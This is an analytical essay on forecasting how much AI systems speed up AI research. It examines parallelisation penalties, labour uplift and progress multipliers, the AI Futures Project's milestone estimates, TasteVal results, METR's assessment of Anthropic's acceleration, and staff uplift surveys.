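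But Trammell also argues that a fixed exponent is the wrong kind of penalty, because even with an exponent of 0.3 or 0.5, enough researchers can make research go arbitrarily fast. In Trammell's example, a robot factory's productivity won't double within ten minutes however many engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds. At any given time, a company can use only a limited number of researchers, and raising that limit also takes research. If the limit is below 78 times the present staff, the exchange rate calculated from Davidson and Houlden's exponent is meaningless. Trammell treats gains in the intelligence of each AI as a separate way to speed up research that doesn't depend on adding workers.

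No model yet includes a measurement of this limit. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. This would show at what point extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. The results would be less informative about research where choosing the problem is the hard part.

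*Does AI speed up research?* describes a related problem. In March 2026, AI agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work, but running an agent twice didn't produce two weeks' worth. The article compares an agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low branches. The robot may pick as many apples as a person, but once the low apples are gone, a second robot of the same height is useless. Agents can now do longer tasks, which is like making the robot taller, but a second robot of the same height still can't reach anything the first one couldn't.

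Copies of an AI also tend to share its mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. The parallelisation penalties in these models are mostly guesses informed by human teams, whose members disagree with each other, so the penalties may be too mild for copies.

Suppose a hundred people rate a proposed experiment and their errors are unrelated. The error in their average rating is then typically a tenth of one person's. If the raters are instead copies of one AI whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average rating from a hundred copies, or even a million, is only about as accurate as the average from two independent raters with the same individual skill.

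Making the copies more different from each other removes this problem, whereas top-level taste only makes each rater more accurate. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies would be worth about nine independent raters. AI teams are currently much less varied in their thinking than human teams, but Trammell expects that further training could eventually make them more varied.

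## From human equivalents to the speed of research

A forecaster can know how many researchers an AI is worth without knowing how fast AI will improve. When people say that AI makes research "twice as fast", they may mean any of three things. Labour uplift is how many times more work the staff get done with AI than without it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves. The pace of overall AI progress also includes growth in training compute, which depends mostly on how many chips a company can get.

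In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a labour uplift of four means that the company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work every hour.

### Why doubling staff output doesn't double progress

To estimate how much a limited supply of chips holds research back, Kwa (2026) uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

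software speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Compute here means chips for experiments. If staff output doubles but the number of chips stays the same, software improves 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). Doubling the speed of improvement takes 3.5 times the staff output.

Software is also only part of AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, better algorithms account for about half of AI scaling since 2020. If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, the overall pace is the average of 1 (for compute) and the progress multiplier (for software). Doubling staff output therefore makes overall AI progress only 1.23 times as fast.

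| Labour uplift | Progress multiplier | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 7.4 | 3 | 2 |

The table's figures are simple calculations from Greenblatt's exponents and an even split of progress between software and compute. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its past pace, which they call a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times more productive. The calculations show why, since the more productive employees speed up overall progress by less than 20%, while a 1.7-fold pace requires almost five times the staff output. The requirement falls to 3.8 times if software improves tenfold a year and training compute grows 3.6-fold, because software then makes up nearly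 two thirds of progress.

The distinction between software progress and overall progress also matters for Anthropic's threshold of a doubled rate of progress. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and that the doubling must plausibly come from AI automating research. Kwa worried that a company might not reach a doubling until labour uplift was about 3.5, with over 90% of coding automated. But an uplift of 3.5 would double only the speed of software progress. Doubling the overall pace would take an uplift of about 7.4, so the threshold would come even later than Kwa feared.

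A company can truthfully report very different numbers depending on what it measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code output per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. Their total output then rises by a factor of 2.8, the square root of eight. Greenblatt's formula converts this into a progress multiplier of 1.8. If software and compute contribute equally to progress, the overall pace is about 1.4 times what it was.

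The 2.8 figure hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will move to other tasks, so code output can rise eightfold only if AI has made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time. If it is a good substitute, they will code nearly all day, and a smaller speedup explains the eightfold rise. Over a wide range of assumptions, Kwa gets between 2.75 and 2.91. This assumes that researchers spend their time sensibly and that the new code is as valuable as the old. Kwa's central estimate is a bit lower, at about 2.5.

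Growing compute makes it harder to tell how much AI has contributed. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which on Greenblatt's formula makes software improve 1.6 times as fast even without labour uplift. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to give them more chips. Allowing for this, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, compared with METR's guess of about 80%. A forecaster who wants to know what AI labour does by itself should exclude the effect of the extra chips, even if AI indirectly made them useful, because a company can't keep multiplying its chips just because its researchers could use them.

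Greenblatt's formula is also a Cobb-Douglas function, so it sets no limit on how much extra labour can speed up research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a roughly twofold speedup from labour already rules out the view that scarce compute makes extra labour almost useless. He still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, when the formula is least reliable.

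### The superhuman coder: five guesses

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland gave each milestone a progress multiplier: 5 for a superhuman coder (SC), 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI). They explained nearly every step, so readers can check the numbers and change the assumptions.

Their multiplier is the number of weeks a company without AI would need to match the software progress that a real company makes in one week with AI. The hypothetical company has the same compute, but its staff is what past hiring trends would predict rather than the real company's actual staff. Otherwise, the real company could raise its multiplier by firing people, because the hypothetical company would lose them too and make slower progress.

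An SC makes coding about 100 times faster, so other things limit research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed the size of four gains and one loss:

| Effect of an SC | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| The most important project can use all the chips for a while | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Researchers find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Bugs and failed runs waste less compute | 1.2 to 2 times |
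| Each experiment tests more | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| All copies share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

The largest gain comes from faster switching between coding and experiments. At present, giving a team all the company's chips instead of a fifth might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. With an SC, the team could start its next experiment almost immediately, so the extra chips could make it about five times as fast. The company could then move its chips to whichever project mattered most.

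Multiplying the five effects gives 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded this down to 5. They had left out the SC's help with choosing experiments and building better training environments, which would raise the figure, but the same approach had given them an implausibly high number for SAR.

### The superhuman AI researcher: 417, 26 or 24

They got that number, 417, by starting from the SC's multiplier of 5 and guessing the sizes of seven further effects. The most important were better research choices from having many AIs think about each one (a factor of 2 to 8) and from each AI having better taste (a factor of 1.5 to 5). They discarded the result because it felt too high and two estimates they trusted more came out near 25.

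They had another good reason to distrust it. One of the other estimates uses interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a similar scenario. Their direct answers averaged about 5, but their estimates for the separate effects multiplied to about 14. Effects like these overlap. For example, if an AI stops a bad experiment after an hour, making that experiment smaller saves very little more.

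The same problem affects the SC estimate, which Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced only from 5.8 to 5. If the logarithms of both estimates are too high by the same proportion as those of the interview answers, the SAR estimate falls from 417 to about 40 and the SC estimate from 5.8 to about 2.9. A multiplier of 5 for SC may therefore be too high even if 25 for SAR is about right.

The estimate of 26 starts from a company's present staff and changes one thing at a time. First, everyone works 30 times as fast, but the company gets no more chips, so each researcher has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland had asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would go with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because work at leading AI companies needs more compute, then extrapolated to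 22% for a thirtieth. Working 30 times as fast at 22% efficiency makes research about 7 times as fast as it is now.

Their formula gives 26%, which would make the result nearly 8. This error matters much less than the decision to replace 60% with 40%, since the unadjusted survey answer would have given a factor of 14. Lifland preferred about 10 because AI doesn't need to sleep, while Kokotajlo kept 7.

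Next, the company gets 30 times as many workers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed would triple its speed. Making everyone as good as the best researcher multiplies the speed by another 2.5, the figure derived from their survey of eight friends. Finally, the AIs are mostly copies of each other and lack the variety of a human staff, which they "wildly guess" cuts the speed to between 25% and 95% of what it would otherwise be, or about half. The product of 7, 3, 2.5 and 0.5 is about 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

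The estimate of 24 comes from Davidson and colleagues' March 2024 interviews. The five interviewees imagined 30 AI copies of everyone at their company, each working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing as usual. They expected overall AI progress to be between 1.5 and 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this mean to get software progress alone, then multiplied by the same 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best. That gives 25, and their simulation gave 24.

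The close agreement between the two estimates surprised Kokotajlo and Lifland, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Both estimates use the same figure of 2.5. For 30 fast copies of everyone on the present staff, the step-by-step estimate gives a multiplier of 21 and the interviews give 10. The totals agree only because Kokotajlo and Lifland halved the step-by-step estimate for lost diversity but not the interview estimate. The interviewees had imagined copies of every employee, so their answers didn't already account for the lost diversity of a workforce of near-identical AIs. With the same discount, the interviews imply a multiplier of about 12 for SAR.

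### From 25 to 250 and 2,000

The remaining multipliers build on the 25. Squaring the survey's 3.25 for research taste gives a tenfold gain from SAR to SIAR, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the gap between a superintelligent AI researcher and artificial superintelligence was 1.25 times the gap between a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligent one. This would raise the multiplier another 18-fold, but they expected diminishing returns, so they reduced the increase to 8-fold and arrived at a multiplier of 2,000.

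| Part of the conversion | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SC multiplier | 5 | Five guesses, rounded down |
| Thirty times the speed | 7 | Six survey answers, lowered by a guess |
| Thirty times the workers | 3 | Guess |
| Everyone as good as the best | 2.5 | Eight survey answers, with a guess that half the gain applies |
| Lost diversity | About 0.5 | Guess |
| Thirty fast copies of everyone, overall progress | 5 | Five interviews |
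| SAR to SIAR | 10 | The same eight people's answers about taste, squared |
| SIAR to ASI | 8 | Guess |

No row in the table contains a measured speedup, and all the survey and interview answers came from fewer than twenty people. The steady progression from 5 to 2,000 therefore reflects a few people's intuitions about talent more than any observed trend. Perhaps no one could have done better in early 2025, when no AI could do most of a researcher's job.

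These multipliers have a large effect on the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought human researchers would take 19 years to get from SAR to SIAR. At a constant 25 times that pace, it would take about nine months. In their simulation the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 along the way, which cuts the time to less than four months.

### The same AI workforce with different humans as the benchmark

In the step-by-step estimate, only the factor of 2.5 depends directly on how good the reference humans are. The table below keeps the other factors fixed at 7 for speed, 3 for the number of workers and about 0.5 for lost diversity, which multiply to about 10. The top row is Kokotajlo and Lifland's, and the other two are recalculated from their inputs.

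| Average quality of the AI workforce | Quality factor | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| The company's best researcher | 2.5 | About 26 |
| The company's present mix of researchers | 1 | About 10 |
| The company's median researcher | 0.4 | About 4 |

The factor for median researchers is 0.4, or 2.5 divided by 6.25, because a company where everyone matches the best is 6.25 times as fast as one where everyone matches the median. The top and bottom rows would differ by a factor of 6.25 whatever the other three numbers were. Starting from the interviews instead gives almost the same three results, or about half of each after a discount for lost diversity.

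The bottom row is very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 90% interval for the quality factor, 1.25 to 5, gives a multiplier for median AI of 2 to 8. If AI workers were as varied as human staff, all three multipliers would double.

Even so, knowing that AI can do the whole job of a researcher isn't enough for a forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that getting from an automated median researcher to a SAR would take five years of human research. A forecaster who applies the SAR multiplier of 26 from the start will expect this to take ten weeks. If the multiplier instead starts at 4 and rises to 26 as the AI improves, it takes more than six months.

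### Would a company put median AI in charge?

An SC has a higher multiplier than a workforce of automated median researchers would have (5 versus 4), even though an SC mainly helps with coding. The main reason is that with an SC, the company's best scientists stay in charge. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined them managing large teams of AI agents that quickly carry out their ideas. The calculation for median AI excludes those scientists and therefore their judgement.

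The difference between 4 and 5 is too small to prove this, since the two numbers come from different methods and have wide ranges. The order reverses if research taste is the only skill that matters after full automation. The gap between median and best is then 3.25 instead of 6.25, and median AI gets a multiplier of nearly 6.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also guessed that, without any humans to improve its taste, an SC's labour would be more valuable than that of the company's median researcher but less valuable than that of a researcher at the 90th percentile, since excellent engineering would partly make up for poor taste. If value is lognormally distributed and the best of 1,000 researchers is worth 6.25 times the median, this corresponds to a multiplier between about 4 and 9. So we can't tell from their numbers whether a company with an SC would go faster or slower without its researchers.

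A sensible company wouldn't remove good researchers just because median AI had arrived. It could ignore their advice, so keeping them shouldn't slow it down, apart from the time spent asking them. That time matters, because an AI that works 30 times as fast as a person could do a month of work while the person spends a day on a decision. The company would probably have its best people choose the main research directions and let AI make the thousands of smaller decisions.

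A lab could still end up with median AI in charge by mistake. If its evaluators wrongly concluded that the AI matched its best researchers, managers would expect the multiplier to rise from 5 to 26 when they handed over all decisions, but it would fall to 4. The same could happen without anyone being fired, if researchers started approving proposals they had no time to read.

### Calculating the multiplier

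In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project now calculates "AI software R&D uplift" from coding labour, research taste and compute, instead of assigning a fixed multiplier to each milestone. The uplift changes as AI improves. This lets readers compare an SC and a fully automated research staff on the same scale, using one method.

The table applies the December model's formula for research effort. It keeps the weight of 0.66 on compute and assumes that AI makes coding 100 times faster, as in the April estimate for SC. These are simple calculations, not output from the full model.

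| Who chooses experiments | Multiplier from the December formula | April 2025 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff and AI at the 25th percentile | 3.5 | 5 (SC) |
| Human staff and median AI | 3.9 | – |
| Median AI alone | 3.1 | 4 (recalculated) |
| AI as good as the top researcher | 12 | 25 (SAR) |
| AI at the SIAR level | 160 | 250 (SIAR) |

As expected, under the formula median AI helps a little when it works alongside the human staff, and removing the humans makes the company about a fifth slower. If the human staff instead has the effective taste of 1.92 implied by the April forecast, the multiplier for median AI alone falls to 1.8, and removing the humans would nearly halve the company's speed.

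The December multipliers are lower than April's by a factor of only about 1.4 to 2. They also leave out any benefit from AI thinking faster about which experiments to run. Most of the delay in the new forecasts therefore has other causes.

With median parameters, the date for SC moved from January 2027 in one version of the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller projected effect of AI on research before SC arrives. Including compute for experiments added about a year, and so did slower projected growth in compute and staff. Updated parameters, mostly for coding ability, added the rest.

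Part of those two years came from correcting a mistake in the old timelines model, which assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the new model, faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. If ideas get harder to find at the median rate, a permanent doubling of effort eventually makes software about nine times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. As the gap approaches ninefold, software's rate of improvement falls back to what it would have been without the doubling.

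The rest came from lower speedups before SC. The old model assumed that an AI halfway to SC, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half the speedup on a logarithmic scale. If the multiplier is 1 at the start and 5 at SC, it would be about 2.2 at the halfway point. A bug raised the old figures further and accounted for about half the difference between the models. In the new model, partial automation of coding helps less because the remaining human work and the supply of chips limit the speed of research.

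The new model also predicts a slower median takeoff from SC to ASI, though it gives a 38% chance that takeoff will be at least as fast as the old median of about a year. Lifland thought the model's predicted takeoff was somewhat too slow. The model gave a 43% chance of getting from an automated coder to ASI within three years, which he raised to 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

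The correction for early speedups may have gone too far. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speedup from METR's assessment, which put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. METR's estimate is for one company and has a wide range, but the cruder forecast from April 2025 seems to have been closer on this point than the model that replaced it.

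## How present AI systems compare with human researchers

METR's estimate compares Anthropic now with Anthropic in the past. Other recent measurements compare AI with hired experts, a research institute's employees, or people using an older AI. These measurements also cover different skills, so the same AI can do better than the humans in one test and worse in another.

### Experiment design against hired experts

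In TasteVal, the reference human is the best expert on each task. Jaffe and Sherburn hired people with directly relevant experience who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

To keep coding skill out of the comparison, the participant, human or AI, only describes experiments in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and reports the numbers without suggesting what to do next. Nobody tells it whether a person or an AI wrote the description. If a description leaves out an important choice, a monitoring system sends it back so the coding agent never has to make research decisions. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip, within 120 hours of real time.

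The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one. The participant gets about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and chooses 500 million of them to train a small language model. All nine languages count equally towards the score, but the text includes 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. To do well, the participant has to work out how often to repeat the Zulu text and how much junk to remove from the Chinese.

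Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 2.3 times the experts' compute efficiency (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0 also scored above the experts' level of 1, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and an AI's results often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks.

The comparison favours the experts in one respect, because each human score is the best of about three attempts, whereas an AI's score is an average over six. An attempt by Opus 5.5 also cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert's, so a company could buy 32 AI attempts for the price of one human attempt. However, the experts were disadvantaged by having to get used to an odd way of working. The monitor rejected between five and six of their descriptions per attempt, mostly for missing details, but only about one for every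 two attempts by Opus 5.5. Rejections didn't use up chip time, so this disadvantage probably matters less than the best-of-three rule.

Separating research from coding doesn't seem to have lowered Opus 4.8's performance. It scored 0.84 when it worked through the coding agent and 0.80 when it wrote its own code.

How long an AI thinks makes a bigger difference. Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 at low, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum effort, so the same system can be clearly worse or slightly better than the experts. A forecaster comparing Opus 5.0 with human researchers therefore needs to specify how much it thinks per experiment.

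The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. The AI, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for improvement.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 final submissions by AI systems, and it found none with a new component. None of the experts' submissions had one either. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed a component. TasteVal therefore provides little evidence about whether AI systems or experts are more original, because experts with 40 hours on one chip apparently don't need to be original.

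### Why efficiency doubles so much faster than scores

The best systems' compute efficiency has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results still doubles every 14.6 months.

An AI's efficiency can rise much more than its score, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a human expert scores 0.80 after 10 hours, 0.92 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. An AI that takes 40 hours to reach its final score of 0.80 has an efficiency of 0.25, because the expert reached that score in 10. A better AI reaches 1.00 in 20 hours, half the expert's time, and ends at 1.08, so its efficiency is 2. The final score is 35% higher, but efficiency is eight times higher because the expert needed another 30 hours to get from 0.80 to 1.00.

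The real figures look similar. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, efficiency rose from 0.28 to 2.30, also about eightfold, while the final score rose from 0.70 to 1.14, where the expert's score is 1. Opus 5.5 therefore matches the expert's result in less than half the chip time, but if it uses all 40 hours, its final score is only 14% higher.

A company benefits from the full gain in efficiency if it would otherwise have spent the chips on those last few points. The slower trend is more useful to a planner predicting how much results will improve next year with the same chips and deadline.

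Another measure of taste has improved slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI systems to predict an experiment's score from its description and the results so far. This skill is part of taste because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Since GPT-4 Turbo, AI systems have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

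### How many standard deviations is 2.3?

In the AI Futures Project's August update, Halstead wrote that Opus 5 was at parity with experts in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, where Jaffe and Sherburn work. The published TasteVal score of 1.29 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.33) is consistent with this. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead supported the design of the test. Lifland's and Halstead's August parameters already reflect the early results, so anyone who now raises those parameters because of TasteVal is partly counting the same evidence twice.

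An efficiency of 2.3 is 2.0 standard deviations (interval 0.3 to 3.5) above the experts on the AI Futures Model's scale, where each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.53. The interval covers chance variation in tasks and runs, but not uncertainty about the experts' skill. Nobody has tested where these experts would rank among a leading company's researchers.

The last column of the table gives the time until AI matches the company's top researcher, whose taste is 3.7, if efficiency keeps doubling every three months.

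| TasteVal's expert baseline equals | Taste of Opus 5.5, company median = 1 | Standard deviations from company median | Time to match the top researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company researcher one standard deviation above the median | 3.5 | +3.0 | Days |
| The company's median researcher | 2.3 | +2.0 | 2 months |
| The field's median, if a third of the company's | 0.77 | −0.6 | 7 months |
| The field's median, if a tenth of the company's | 0.23 | −3.5 | 12 months |

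The last two rows use Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses about the gap between the two medians. These guesses probably underrate the experts, several of whom came from leading companies. If the experts are about as good as a company's staff, the best of three will average about 0.8 standard deviations above the median, which is close to the first row. But a specialist willing to spend a couple of weeks on a paid test may not be typical of the staff.

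Opus 5.5 is probably at least as good as the median researcher at a leading company on TasteVal's tasks, and may be close to the best. The comparison does not cover choosing which problems to work on.

### Anthropic against its own past

METR's assessment uses the whole of Anthropic between March 2024 and October 2025, including its staff and chips, as the baseline, rather than an individual person. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, chips, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

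The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to on well-specified tasks, and wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

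The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the wider comparison misleading.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that results from public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. The data points that rule this out come from models Anthropic hasn't released, so outsiders can't tell from public models whether the faster progress has lasted.

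METR found other evidence more informative than AECI, but Anthropic redacted most of it, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations, and says that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic has been more cautious in public. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the true factor was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that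 those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which fits the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues use. Tadepalli puts AI's share at less than half, which implies a speedup from AI of less than 1.45-fold. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

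### People using a newer AI

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tests how much a better AI helps an individual researcher, which a company-wide estimate can't show. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, which served as the reference. Everyone had eight hours of working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

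Fixing the task is a good choice because it stops people from using a better AI to take on different work, a shift that makes ordinary productivity figures hard to interpret. But the pilot's 1.8-fold speedup is for Fable 5 relative to Opus 4.6, not relative to working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 gave no help on this task, the figure is 1.8. Because the 1.8 compares times to reach a fixed result, it can exaggerate a small difference in results, as TasteVal's efficiency figure can.

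The gap between similar models is larger when they work without people. In TasteVal, Fable 5.1 is 4.3 times as efficient as Opus 4.6. The tasks are different, and Fable 5.1 is a newer version than the one in the pilot, but human involvement in the pilot may also explain part of the difference. A researcher can spot a weaker AI's bad ideas and steer it towards better ones, so its disadvantage is smaller when it works with a person. Comparing AI systems working alone may therefore overstate how much a new one speeds up a human team.

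### Researchers judging themselves

Surveys of labour uplift use the respondent working without AI as the reference human. Anthropic's staff have reported rapidly rising uplift, shown here beside lower estimates from other people.

| Estimate | Uplift |
|---|---|
| Heavy users of Claude Code at Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 1.25 (median) |
| Power users at Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | 2 (median), over 3 (average) |
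| Anthropic staff, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 (geometric mean) |
| Anthropic staff, internal models, informal reports in late 2026 | About 12 |
| METR's experiment with software developers | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Greenblatt, all AI research labour, cited in August 2026 | 1.7 |
| Kokotajlo, coding only, August 2026 | 2 (median estimate) |

The experiment with developers is the only row that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but its figures are probably too low. An earlier METR study, with data from the first half of 2025, found that AI made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with the larger experiment METR began next. More and more developers refused to take part because they would have had to do some of the work without AI, and AI presumably helped those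 developers most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

The self-reports are probably too high. Hjalmar Wijk of METR, in a thread shared by the LessWrong user wunan, suspected that the figures for Opus 4.5 were inflated, and someone replying pointed out that people in METR's earlier study had overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) criticised another survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the uplift in April was fourfold.

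One can also estimate uplift from the pace of progress. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.2-fold in May 2026. With Greenblatt's formula and an even split between software and compute, that speedup requires an uplift of only about 1.8, less than half of what Anthropic's staff had reported in April. A 1.7-fold speedup in the autumn requires an uplift of about 4.9, also less than half of the reported 12. This suggests that the staff overstate their uplift by a factor of two or more, but that its steep rise is real.

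Cotra gets a higher figure for the autumn and so finds the staff more believable. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight and estimates that doubling overall progress takes four to nine times the labour, then raises this to about ten because several months of faster progress have used up the easy ideas. The estimate assumes that AI caused the whole doubling, but METR attributes only part of it to AI.

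Biased surveys might still show how fast uplift is growing. The AI Futures Project subtracts 1 from each uplift figure, so that no help counts as zero, and estimates how quickly the remainder doubles. When the figure rises from 1.25 to 4, the remainder grows from 0.25 to 3, which is more than three doublings in seven months. The group lengthened the doubling time from two months to about three and a half because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months after hearing other researchers' impressions.

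This method works if people always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion, but not if they exaggerate the whole figure. If every answer is 20% too high, the true figures are 1.04 and 3.3, and the gain has grown more than 50-fold instead of 12-fold. The surveys also covered different groups and used different averages, so the doubling time is little more than a guess.

### Ordinary employees and outside contractors

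In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six AI systems on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that the institute expects of its staff. Even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short, although they lead Epoch's capabilities index and are newer than the systems in TasteVal.

This is consistent with the uplift estimates, because a draft that isn't good enough to use can still save its editor half a day. But it is evidence against AI being able to replace researchers, since a company that would rather dismiss its researchers than give up AI needs AI whose work is acceptable without someone to fix it. Epoch's staff don't train frontier models, though, so an AI could fail their tasks and still be an excellent coder.

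TasteVal suggests a possible reason why the two tests disagree. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had known how their work would be scored, so the comparison is unfair to the AI, and with so few tasks the drop could be chance. But much of the work at organisations like Epoch has no score to check against. If AI loses half its efficiency on such work, a system that looks slightly better than an expert on scored tasks would be clearly worse there.

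METR's time horizons use another kind of reference human. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Those people differ widely in how well they know the code. In METR's original 2025 study, hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a codebase as its maintainers did. A task that takes a contractor ten hours may therefore take a maintainer between half an hour and two hours.

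An AI company's staff are like the maintainers because they know their own code. A forecaster who treats ten hours of a contractor's work as ten hours of a staff member's overstates the AI's time horizon by two to four doublings. If horizons double every four months, the forecast will be about 9 to 17 months too early. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, and it now gives more weight to coding uplift.

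Better tests may not solve the problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's latest evaluations of public models that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### From these measurements to SAR in 2027

In August 2026 even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029. By November, after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues all thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reached these views in several ways.

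| Method | SAR arrives | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 | Recent progress and the model's taste parameters |
| Labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff's own reports |
| Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation | Late 2027 | A graph published by Anthropic |
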